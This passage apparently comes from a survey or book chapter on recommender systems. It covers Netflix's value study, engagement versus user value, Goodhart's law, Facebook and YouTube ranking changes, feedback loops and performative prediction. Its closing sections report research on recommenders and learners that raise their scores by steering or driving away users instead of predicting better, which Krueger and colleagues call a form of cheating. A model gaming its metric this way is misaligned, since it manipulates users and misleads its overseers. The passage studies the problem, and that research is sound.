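Measuring a recommender's total effect requires comparing it with something much simpler, because the small gains between one version and the next don't show it. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for Netflix in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. All of them had worked for Netflix, as employees or as a paid contractor.

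A recommender shows people titles they are likely to watch, and many would have found those titles without it. To separate the recommender's effect from people's existing tastes, Zielnicki and colleagues modeled each day on Netflix as a choice between watching one title and watching nothing. In the model, a title is more appealing if it fits the person's viewing history, and it gets a bonus if Netflix recommends it prominently. Netflix's system varies its recommendations slightly at random to learn, which helped them estimate the bonus. They used five weeks of data from two million American users, who had about 7,000 titles to choose from.

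They then simulated replacing Netflix's recommender. Engagement, meaning the chance that a person watches anything on a given day, would fall by 16% with random recommendations, by 12% if everyone saw the most popular titles, and by 4% with a plain version of matrix factorization. Matrix factorization describes each user and each title by a short list of numbers inferred from past viewing. Netflix relied on methods of this kind about ten years earlier.

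These figures depend on the model's accuracy, because Netflix didn't switch off its recommender. Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix showed some categories of titles more often and others less. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did watch. This is good evidence that the model works for small changes in the recommendations, but weaker evidence that it works for a complete replacement. Zielnicki and colleagues think the true losses would probably be larger, since users would come to trust bad recommendations less. But the older technique in the simulation was a basic, untuned version, which may exaggerate the progress since then.

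The study also finds that people to whom Netflix recommends a title are much more likely to watch it than the average person who doesn't get that recommendation. It estimates that about 51% of the difference exists because the system picked people who were already more inclined to watch the title. Another 7% is the effect that the recommendation would have on anybody, and the remaining 42% exists because the people it picked respond more strongly to the recommendation.

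The result could be larger or smaller on a short-video feed than on Netflix. Netflix subscribers choose from a small catalog of long programs, whereas an app like Kuaishou selects from around a billion videos and gets a reaction within seconds to each one it shows. Zielnicki and colleagues make no claim about whether the extra viewing made people better off.

### How well do feeds predict people?

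Narayanan gives a reason to doubt that feeds are as powerful as their reputation suggests. On most platforms, he writes, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts that the algorithm recommends, and even on TikTok the rate is only a little over 5%. The rates are this low despite an enormous amount of data. He estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos. He attributes the low rates to how hard people are to predict, not to poor engineering. With a good interface, a wrong guess matters little because the user can swipe it away.

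A system that misses 95 times out of 100 does not understand any user well enough to predict what that person will do next, let alone direct it.

A low engagement rate is weak evidence that a model's predictions are inaccurate. If the model gives each of 100 posts a 1% chance of a like, and the user likes one of them, the predicted rate was exactly right. Judging how well the system selects posts also requires knowing how often users would engage with posts picked at random. If that rate were 0.1%, a rate of 1% would be a tenfold improvement.

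The rate also depends on which reaction one counts. In Kuaishou's evaluation of OneRec with 512 candidates, the company's ranking model estimated about a 4% chance of a like and a 54% chance of a substantial viewing. A platform that optimizes for time can succeed with users who rarely press a button.

Narayanan still considers the algorithms powerful and dangerous because they are accurate in the aggregate. In his view, they are good at spotting posts that will appeal to many people and at matching unusual posts with the few who might like them. The earlier arithmetic supports this view. A predictor with a correlation of only 0.1 wastes most of its 30 bits on any one choice, but an advantage of 0.6 standard deviations on every item adds up over a day of scrolling.

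## When engagement and what people value come apart

An advantage in engagement that adds up over a day of scrolling benefits the platform. It also benefits users if the most engaging items are the ones they value more. Researchers measure value by, for example, asking people whether a post was worth their time or whether they want to see more like it. Engagement and value are usually correlated to some extent, since people tend to click on things they expect to like. But a feed shows only the few items at the top of its ranking, and the two can diverge there even if they are correlated across the other available items.

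### A weak proxy under strong selection

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. If a school's funding depends on exam scores, its teachers may drill exam questions, and scores will rise faster than learning. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms it.

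A flawed proxy can also hold up well. Suppose a feed chooses among 1,000 items, and that predicted engagement and true value follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.3. This is a weak relationship, in which engagement accounts for only 9% of the variation in value. The earlier formula for selecting on an imperfect prediction applies here too, with value in place of viewing time. For 1,000 items, *m*ₙ is 3.24, so the item with the highest predicted engagement will on average beat the mean value by

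$$0.3 \times 3.24 \approx 0.97$$

standard deviations. An item that far above the mean is better than about 83% of the stock. The proxy misses 70% of the possible gain, but the user is still much better off than with a random item. Choosing among a million items raises the gain to about 1.46. Under these assumptions, harder selection always helps.

The result depends on the bell curve, in which engagement and value have the same relationship at the top as in the middle. A real stock may contain items that hold people's attention but that few people value. Suppose one item in a hundred is bait, which always gets more engagement than ordinary items and has a value one standard deviation below their average. If the feed picks the most engaging of 10 random items, the chance that they include bait is 10%, and the user still gains 0.32 standard deviations of value on average. With 100 items, the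 chance is 63% and the user loses 0.36 on average. With 1,000, the feed nearly always picks bait and the user loses about one standard deviation. If bait scores five standard deviations above ordinary items on engagement, the correlation between engagement and value across the whole stock is still about 0.22, so a company that checked only the correlation would miss the problem.

Mathematicians have studied the same effect by looking at how often extreme values occur. They treat the measure as the true value plus an error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the error is independent of the true value, and extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme true values, then the items with the highest scores are on average no better than random ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and constructs a case in which large errors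 occur where the true value is low, so maximizing the measure minimizes the true value. Both results describe what happens as selection keeps getting stronger. A feed can't strengthen selection indefinitely, because click probabilities and viewing time are bounded, but the bait example shows that harm can start much earlier.

Facebook found signs of such a reversal in its own data. It asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Among the posts with the widest reach, especially the top 1 or 2 percent, users rated a smaller share good and a larger share bad than average. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites this internal analysis in its account of a workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms and several research institutions. It also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief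 executive, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

The stock of posts and videos also changes, because the people who make them learn what the ranking favors. If bait grows from 1% of the stock to 5%, the feed that picks the best of 10 goes from a gain of 0.32 standard deviations to a loss of 0.12, even if the ranker stays the same. In 2019, a Facebook analysis found that foreign administrators, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had already drawn a lot of engagement.

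### Two selves with one account

Engagement can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' happiness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

Their model divides each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to one item at a time, and a deliberating self, which thinks ahead. Four numbers describe a session:

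- *v* is the average value of an item to the deliberating self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes.
- *q*, the span, is the chance after each item that the deliberating self is still interested.
- *p*, the moreishness, is the chance that an item makes the impulsive self go straight on to the next one.

At first, the deliberating self is interested and gains *v* − *W* from each item. This lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that it wants to leave, but the impulsive self carries on for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of these costs *W* and brings nothing. Expected engagement *T*, counted in items, and expected net utility *S* are therefore

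$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The deliberating self foresees all of this. If *S* would be negative, the user never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 3 and *q* is 0.9, so the deliberating self wants ten items on average. The company then makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness *p* | Items per session | Net utility |
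|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement nearly triples while utility falls almost to nothing, and then the user suddenly quits. Until then, a company that tracked only session length would see steady progress. It could not distinguish this case from one in which it raised the span *q* from 0.9 to 0.95 with *p* at zero, which would double both session length, to 20 items, and utility, to 40.

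Making content more moreish can benefit the user, since an enjoyable video may appeal to both selves. If *v* rises steadily from 3 toward 4 as *p* rises from 0 toward 1, utility climbs from 20 to about 24.7 at *p* = 0.68, where the user sees about 12 items. Raising *p* further increases engagement to a maximum of about 40 items, at which point utility is zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content gives the user less utility than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or combine a longer span with a lower value per item. The second case can happen even if the user has no impulsive self. Suppose a short set of cooking videos is worth 4 per item and satisfies the user after five, while a padded set is worth 2 per item and takes ten. If *W* is 1, the short set gives a utility of 15 and the padded one gives 10, but the padded one gets twice the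 engagement.

They also give conditions under which maximizing engagement is nearly harmless. If *p* is never above some small number α, and the average value of the content is always within β of some figure *v*₀, then the user loses at most

$$2\beta T^{*}+\frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha}$$

where *T*\* is the engagement at the point that is best for the user. With α at 0.05, β at 0.1, *v*₀ at 3 and *T*\* at 10, the loss is at most 2.2, out of a utility of about 20. Engagement is a good guide when little of the content is moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

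Counting how many people come back seems to be a weak safeguard. In the model, a user returns as long as the visit is worth anything at all, so the count doesn't fall until the whole benefit is gone. Real users differ, and some would leave sooner. A company can learn more by asking people how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. Once sessions are long enough, satisfaction falls with length if *p* is above *q* and rises if *q* is above *p*.

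The model makes important simplifications. It treats every item as an independent draw, assumes that users can roughly predict how much a visit will be worth to them, and counts only the deliberating self's preferences as the user's real ones. Someone who thinks that idle pleasure has value in itself would estimate a smaller loss. The model does not estimate *p* for any real platform, which is a question for research on self-control and excess use.

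### Clicks, watch time and stars at YouTube

YouTube has changed what it counts as a good recommendation several times. Until 2012, its search results and suggestions favored videos that got clicks. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match and clicks on one video after another, but finds only people talking about the match. In a 2012 statement, YouTube admitted that ranking by clicks had also rewarded revealing thumbnails.

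In March 2012, YouTube began ranking suggested videos by how much they added to viewing time, including time spent on the videos that followed. It later extended the change to search. Views fell by 20% immediately, while total viewing time rose. YouTube took the extra viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. In the two-selves model, this inference is sound if the extra time comes from a longer span, but not if it comes from moreishness.

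Video makers adapted within months. Some shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others made theirs longer to get more minutes of viewing. YouTube told both groups that these tactics could backfire, because the ranking favored videos that led to a longer session overall.

YouTube later decided that some minutes of watching are worth more than others. Cristos Goodrow, who spent over a decade building the recommender, described staying up late watching random videos when learning a language or a recipe would have been a better use of the time. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and only videos with four or five stars count toward what it calls "valued watch time". Few people answer, so a model predicts the ratings everyone else would have given. YouTube checks these predictions against survey answers it kept out of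 the training data.

Surveys also have faults. Participants in a workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said that people rarely choose anything below a 4 on a five-point scale, so some surveys offer mostly superlatives. The options in one YouTube survey ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". YouTube also points out that someone may be very happy with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and similar topics, it therefore has human evaluators judge videos for accuracy and potential harm, and trains a model to apply their judgments to the rest of the site.

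YouTube now says the goals of its recommender are to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction. The recommender still uses clicks and watch time, and YouTube says the importance of each signal varies from viewer to viewer.

### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" replaced one kind of engagement with another that seemed closer to what people value. Zuckerberg presented it as a move away from passive viewing and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook as a result. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a less public motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using the site.

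Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that staff settled the weights for the new measure in a little over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and used experiments to predict how many more posts people would write if they got more likes or comments. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a substantial comment was worth 30. The multiplier for closeness was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

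Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, noted that the internal document mentions no survey questions about the posts or comments themselves. Under these weights, ten long comments between friends counted as much as 300 likes, whether the comments were congratulations or insults.

The change mostly worked by the company's usual measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and generally increased the number of people using Facebook each day. The documents differ on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that it fell, but a 2019 note described by Metz lists time on the feed among the gains. In repeated surveys that summer, many users said that the quality of their feeds had declined. But in a test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the new ranking led 0.5% more people to report the highest level of satisfaction.

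The publishers and political parties that relied on Facebook for an audience had stronger complaints. In the fall of 2018, BuzzFeed's head, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts on animals and self-care struggled. Peretti said staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But that November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and saw the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and sites.

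In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported what European political parties had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but used what worked.

Public data only partly supports what the parties reported. The analytics firm Sotrender examined the official pages of Polish parties for a report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). It found that negative posts were more likely to get many shares after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But Civic Platform, one of the two largest parties, had already turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and its rival Law and Justice became more positive after 2018. The analysis left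 out unofficial pages, where much of the campaigning took place.

Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, classified 6 million Facebook posts that 97 news outlets in six countries published between January 2020 and April 2024. Only about 13% were negative, and these got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than the others, with no clear difference in shares. This is evidence against the idea that negativity always attracts engagement. It is weaker evidence about the 2018 change, because the data begins two years later and Facebook was reducing the visibility of news for much of the period, as *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) documents. Negative news, such as a post about an earthquake, is also quite different from an attack on a political opponent.

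The change may have made feeds more political in another way. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected the pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed and analyzed 193 million posts from a sample of them. Politics made up about 18% of the posts overall. The political share rose sharply with the 2018 update because the amount of other material shrank. The researchers had no access to the ranked feeds, so they could measure only what people might have seen.

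Facebook's staff proposed several corrections, including no longer favoring posts that were likely to draw comments and shares as they passed from person to person. Early tests on health and civic posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those topics in the spring of 2020. By then Facebook was treating its measure of "meaningful social interactions" as a goal in itself. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the change to other topics if that meant a material loss on that measure.

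Facebook also reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5 and then, in the fall of 2020, to zero. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* reports that an employee had warned years earlier that heavy weights on reactions could favor controversial posts. A summary of the Washington Post's reporting, *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, adds that the cut to zero had no effect on engagement. If so, the weight Facebook had given anger for three years was not needed to sustain engagement.

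### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

The Facebook documents rely heavily on complaints from people who produce posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed readers directly in a study of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and hid the page while it did so. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

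Overall, people rated the tweets that the engagement ranking chose slightly higher than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The ranking also favored tweets with angrier authors, by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.75 among political tweets. Its tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24. These tweets made readers feel angrier and think somewhat worse of those opponents, though a reaction to a single tweet may not last.

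The newest tweets were a demanding comparison for the ranking because they came from accounts users had chosen themselves. Even so, the small difference in ratings contrasts with a large difference in use. According to a 2022 paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite, users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years as an experiment saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from each person's answers. They gave a tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person didn't want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement ranking, mostly because the timeline left out tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility toward the reader's own side than the engagement ranking did, but about as much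 toward opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility fell greatly, and readers saw no more of their own side than before.

The researchers acknowledge limits to the study. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating about twenty tweets in a row is unlike scrolling. The timeline they built from people's answers could include only those tweets, and the engagement ranking had picked about half of them.

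In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers changed how much partisan hostility people saw in their feeds and found no significant effect on how often they reshared or favorited posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. The study therefore doesn't show that hostility itself increases engagement, but a ranker that favors political posts in general could still show people hostile ones.

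### What other signals add

There is also strong evidence that ranking by engagement gives people something they want. When researchers moved some users to a mostly chronological feed for three months in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Several platforms told the workshop that in much longer tests of this kind, retention (how often people choose to come back) stayed substantially lower for months or years. Coming back takes a more deliberate decision than watching the next video, so it is better evidence of value than time spent.

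A chronological feed is not necessarily healthier, either. In the 2020 experiment, it increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But the ordinary feeds in these comparisons used quality scores as well as engagement to rank posts. Quality scores rate an item the same way for every viewer, for example as spam or clickbait. The results therefore support the mixture of signals that platforms actually use, and are weaker evidence about the effects of ranking by engagement alone.

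Surveys can supply another signal. At the workshop, five of the seven platforms said they already asked users about individual items and trained models to predict the answers. One reported a typical correlation of only 0.2 between its predictions and the real answers. Even a signal that weak can help. Suppose predicted engagement has a correlation of 0.3 with value, as in the earlier example, and predicted survey answers have a correlation of 0.2 with value and none with engagement. The best weighted combination then has a correlation of

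$$\sqrt{0.3^2+0.2^2}\approx 0.36$$

with value. Picking the best of 1,000 items by this combination gains 1.17 standard deviations of value instead of 0.97. In exchange, the platform gives up about a sixth of the engagement it could have had.

In a 15-day live test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another live test, Facebook trained a model on people's use of the "x" that dismisses a post. Adding the model's predictions to the ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and reduced the prevalence of inflammatory viral posts by 8 to 10%. But most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of users use such controls. Some people also report or dismiss posts strategically, to hide them from others, so relying on these signals gives people a reason to manipulate them.

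It is less certain whether surveys also help the business. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but some of their other models did not, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence that surveys improve retention.

The evidence for quality scores is better, though their measured effect on engagement depends on how long a company waits. When YouTube began to demote tabloid-style videos in 2015, viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by about three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group. Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more items, but after two years they were less active than other users. Companies typically test a new ranker for one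 or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and a test of that length would probably have favored the version with fewer quality scores.

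## How a system can change the data it learns from

A user who is less active on Facebook after two years leaves fewer records for the next ranker to learn from, and a user whose tastes have changed leaves different ones. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls such a change in the data auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) if the system's own behavior caused it. The distribution is the overall pattern of the data, such as which kinds of people use a service and what they click. If a model learns to predict car crashes from summer data, the pattern will be different in winter, but this is not ADS because the model did not cause the change in weather.

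If developers judge a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, its score can rise because its predictions improve or because it changes its audience in ways that make clicks easier to predict. The second is an example of auto-induced distributional shift (ADS). In news recommendation, Krueger and colleagues regard it as a form of cheating, since the system has changed the task instead of solving it as intended.

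### A different audience or different clicks

Suppose a news site has 50 sports fans, who click on 10% of the political stories they see, and 50 politics fans, who click on 70%. The overall rate is 40%. If half the sports fans leave, the rate rises to 50%, though nobody's interests have changed. Statisticians call this covariate shift, a change in who uses the service. The rate would also rise to 50% if everyone stayed and the sports fans began clicking on 30% of political stories. That would be concept shift, a change in what the same users click. A company that looked only at the overall rate could not tell the two apart.

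Krueger and colleagues give realistic examples of two ways a system can change its data. An outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may change its audience by attracting readers with extreme views and driving moderate ones away. Reading a false news story makes people more likely to believe it, and so presumably more interested in similar stories, which changes what they click on. This second kind of change, called concept shift, is broader than preference shift, which is a change in what a user wants, because people can also click differently for other reasons, such as having learned to recognize clickbait.

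ADS can also be good. If a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision works well, drivers brake and the predicted crashes do not happen, as the designers intended. The system's later data then contains fewer crashes. Krueger and colleagues judge a shift by whether it serves the purpose for which people built the system. Fewer collisions serve the warning system's purpose, but a news audience that has become easier to predict does not serve a recommender's purpose if it was built to predict the interests of the existing readers.

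### Loops that need no incentive

A recommender can change the data it learns from even if nothing in its training rewards the change. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a platform with 1,000 users, 495 in one group and 505 in another. In each round, the platform has something to recommend to 40% of the smaller group and 50% of the larger one. Everyone else leaves, and new users replace them at once, drawn from the two groups in proportion to their current shares. The smaller group shrinks on average to about 470 people after one round and 260 after ten, although the platform has no goal of driving it away.

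Another of their models follows a user's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation moves the opinion part of the way toward the recommended item:

$$x_{\text{next}}=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha r$$

Here *x* is the user's opinion, *r* is the stance of the item, and α is the strength of the item's influence. The platform recommends items with a stance of 1 to users whose opinion is above 0.5 and items with a stance of 0 to everyone else. With α at 0.1, two users who start at 0.52 and 0.48 reach 0.83 and 0.17 after ten recommendations. This recommendation rule depends only on the user's current opinion, so it would push the two users apart even if extreme opinions brought the platform no extra engagement.

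Random recommendations weaken the drift. If one recommendation in five has a random stance, the average stance shown to a user above 0.5 is 0.9, and the user's opinion settles near 0.9 instead of at 1. In simulations with 100 users, De Pasquale and colleagues found that increasing the share of random recommendations reduced both polarization and engagement. They assumed that people engage only with items they agree with, but acknowledge that real users also respond to posts that offend them.

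In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) built a simulation from records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music service Last.fm. Each simulated person picks from the recommender's list with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses independently. The recommender retrains on these choices at regular intervals. When the researchers compared results at the end of the simulation, heavier reliance on recommendations could appear to make each person's choices more varied. But when they held reliance fixed and followed the simulated people over time, variety fell under every recommender they tried.

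The degree of reliance mainly affected how varied people's choices were at first, and had little effect on the later trend. Part of the decline may therefore come from the simulated people's independent choices, since their options lean heavily toward popular items and things they chose before. An earlier simulation by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) had a related result. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), it found that training on data from people who have already seen recommendations makes their behavior more alike without making them better off.

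### Predictions that affect their own accuracy

A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. When a ranker predicts that people will watch a video, it puts the video near the top, where more people watch it. When a traffic app predicts a clear road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a forecast with enough authority and reach changes what people do, and so changes the outcome it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020 under the name performative prediction, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) survey the work that followed in *Performative Prediction*.

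Suppose a feed's current model predicts that a reader will click on a sports story half the time, and the reader does. If a click counts as 1 and no click as 0, the prediction is always off by 0.5, so the average squared error is 0.25. A second model predicts that the reader will click 90% of the time, and if deployed, it would show sports so prominently that the reader came to do so. The second model's error on current data is 0.41, which is worse than the current model's, but it would fall to 0.09 after deployment.

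Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error after deployment into two parts. Call the current model φ and the rival θ, and write *D*(φ) for the data that people produce while φ is running. Then

$$\underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta))}_{0.09}=\underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))}_{0.41}+\underbrace{\big[\text{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta))-\text{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))\big]}_{-0.32}$$

where Risk is the average error. A model can reduce the 0.41 by fitting people as they are now, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. It can reduce the part in brackets by moving people toward behavior that is easier to predict, which they call steering.

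Platforms usually deal with changing data by retraining, which means fitting the model to the latest data, deploying it and repeating. Each round improves only the fit to current data. In the sports example, every new batch of data matches the prediction of 0.5, so retraining never reaches 0.9. The current model is performatively stable, because it is the best fit to the data it produces, but it is not performatively optimal, because another model would have a lower error once deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since nothing in its data contradicts it.

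Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if the error measure is well behaved and the model's influence on the data is small enough. The sports example has two stable models, so it falls outside that guarantee. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the influence is strong, and one of his examples is the prediction of watch time. In a simple version, a video gets *s* minutes of viewing whatever the platform predicts, plus β minutes for every minute predicted, because a higher prediction earns it a more prominent place. If *h* is the current prediction, retraining sets the next one to

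$$h_{\text{next}}=\frac{s+\beta h}{1+\delta}$$

where δ is a penalty that engineers can put on large predictions. Suppose *s* is 4, β is 0.5 and there is no penalty. A prediction that starts at 10 minutes goes to 9, then 8.5, and approaches 8. One that starts at zero goes to 4, 6 and 7, and also approaches 8. The starting prediction stops mattering, and the video ends up with twice the viewing it would get without promotion. If β is above 1, predictions grow without limit unless δ is larger than β − 1.

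When β is the same for every video, retraining ends with the videos ranked in order of *s*, even if the platform's influence is much stronger than the signal. This is reassuring if *s* represents quality, as Hardt suggests it might, but *s* could equally represent the pull of a misleading thumbnail. In Hardt's equations, β can also differ from one video to another, which can change the order. For example, a video with an *s* of 3 and a β of 0.7 ends up at 10 minutes, ahead of the video with an *s* of 4.

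Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) is a broader concept than performative prediction because it also covers systems that act without predicting anything, such as one that learns to play a game. Researchers studying performative prediction have mostly asked where retraining leads and how to find an accurate model despite the feedback. Krueger and colleagues focused more on which learning methods would exploit the feedback to score better.

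### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if some behavior would improve a system's score. The incentive is revealed to a learner if the learning method, given enough capacity and training, would lead the learner to that behavior more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

Suppose some users are harder to predict than others. A recommender would be more accurate if it drove them away, so it has an incentive to do so. A myopic learning method keeps this incentive hidden because it ignores who comes back tomorrow. An outer loop that compares several recommenders after a month might reveal the incentive by favoring the one that has lost those users. Even then, the recommender might not act on the incentive, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which recommendations drive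 people away.

Hiding the incentive to change people's interests does not forbid a recommender from changing them, and it may still do so by accident, as in the loops described earlier. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping people's interests fixed, because people should be free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

### Two tests of short-sighted learners

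Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests to find out which methods keep such incentives hidden. In each, a learner can give up some of its score now for a higher score later. The designers want it to ignore that opportunity, so a learner that takes it fails.

The researchers compared ordinary learning methods with the same methods inside an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, the loop replaces the worst-scoring fifth of the learners with copies of the best-scoring fifth, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

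In the prediction test, a learner guesses two numbers, A and B, in every round. Both normally come from bell curves centered on 0, and B's has a variance of 1. But if the learner's previous guess for B was above 0.5, A is exactly 0. The best guess for both numbers in any single round is 0. Guessing just above 0.5 for B adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in that round, but makes A perfectly predictable in the next. If A's usual variance is more than 0.25, a learner that keeps making the worse guess for B has a lower total error over time.

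The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move and gets these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the learner's reward by 1/2 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. A learner that always defects averages −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so a truly myopic learner should defect.

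The ordinary methods passed both tests almost every time. With population-based training as an outer loop, learners often failed, even though the rewards and the error measure were the same. They failed especially often when the population was large and the outer loop intervened frequently.

One explanation is that an outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than their own training does. Krueger and colleagues tested this by replacing population-based training with an outer loop that added up rewards across rounds. Learners then cooperated in some cases, but only when the sum covered more than one round.

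Population-based training produced cooperation even when it scored learners on a single round, so a longer period cannot be the whole explanation. A learner's past also affects its score. Suppose five learners all cooperate and then one switches to defecting. It gets 1/2 in its first round, and the outer loop copies it. Soon the defectors are playing against their own earlier defections and getting −1/2, while the cooperators still get 0, so the outer loop replaces the defectors with copies of cooperators. The outer loop can favor cooperation without measuring future rewards because a learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated before.

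The same correlation can distort a learner's estimates even without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the average reward of each action. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the learner would defect. But a learner that usually repeats its last move mostly receives 0 for cooperating after cooperation and −1/2 for defecting after defection, and its two estimates can end up almost equal. In 3 of 5 runs that Krueger and colleagues show, Q-learning with a discount factor of zero still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time.

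In a larger set of experiments, Q-learning failed in 10 of 30 runs. It failed only when the researchers started it with cooperation as the previous move and one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a zero discount factor does not guarantee myopic behavior than that Q-learning often fails.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. They ran as many copies of the environment as there were learners and moved every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperated then improved the next round for whichever learner took its place, and gained no advantage over its competitors. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary learners, except in small populations with very frequent selection, where learners still cooperated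 up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also kept Q-learning from cooperating most of the time in any run.

### A simulated news site

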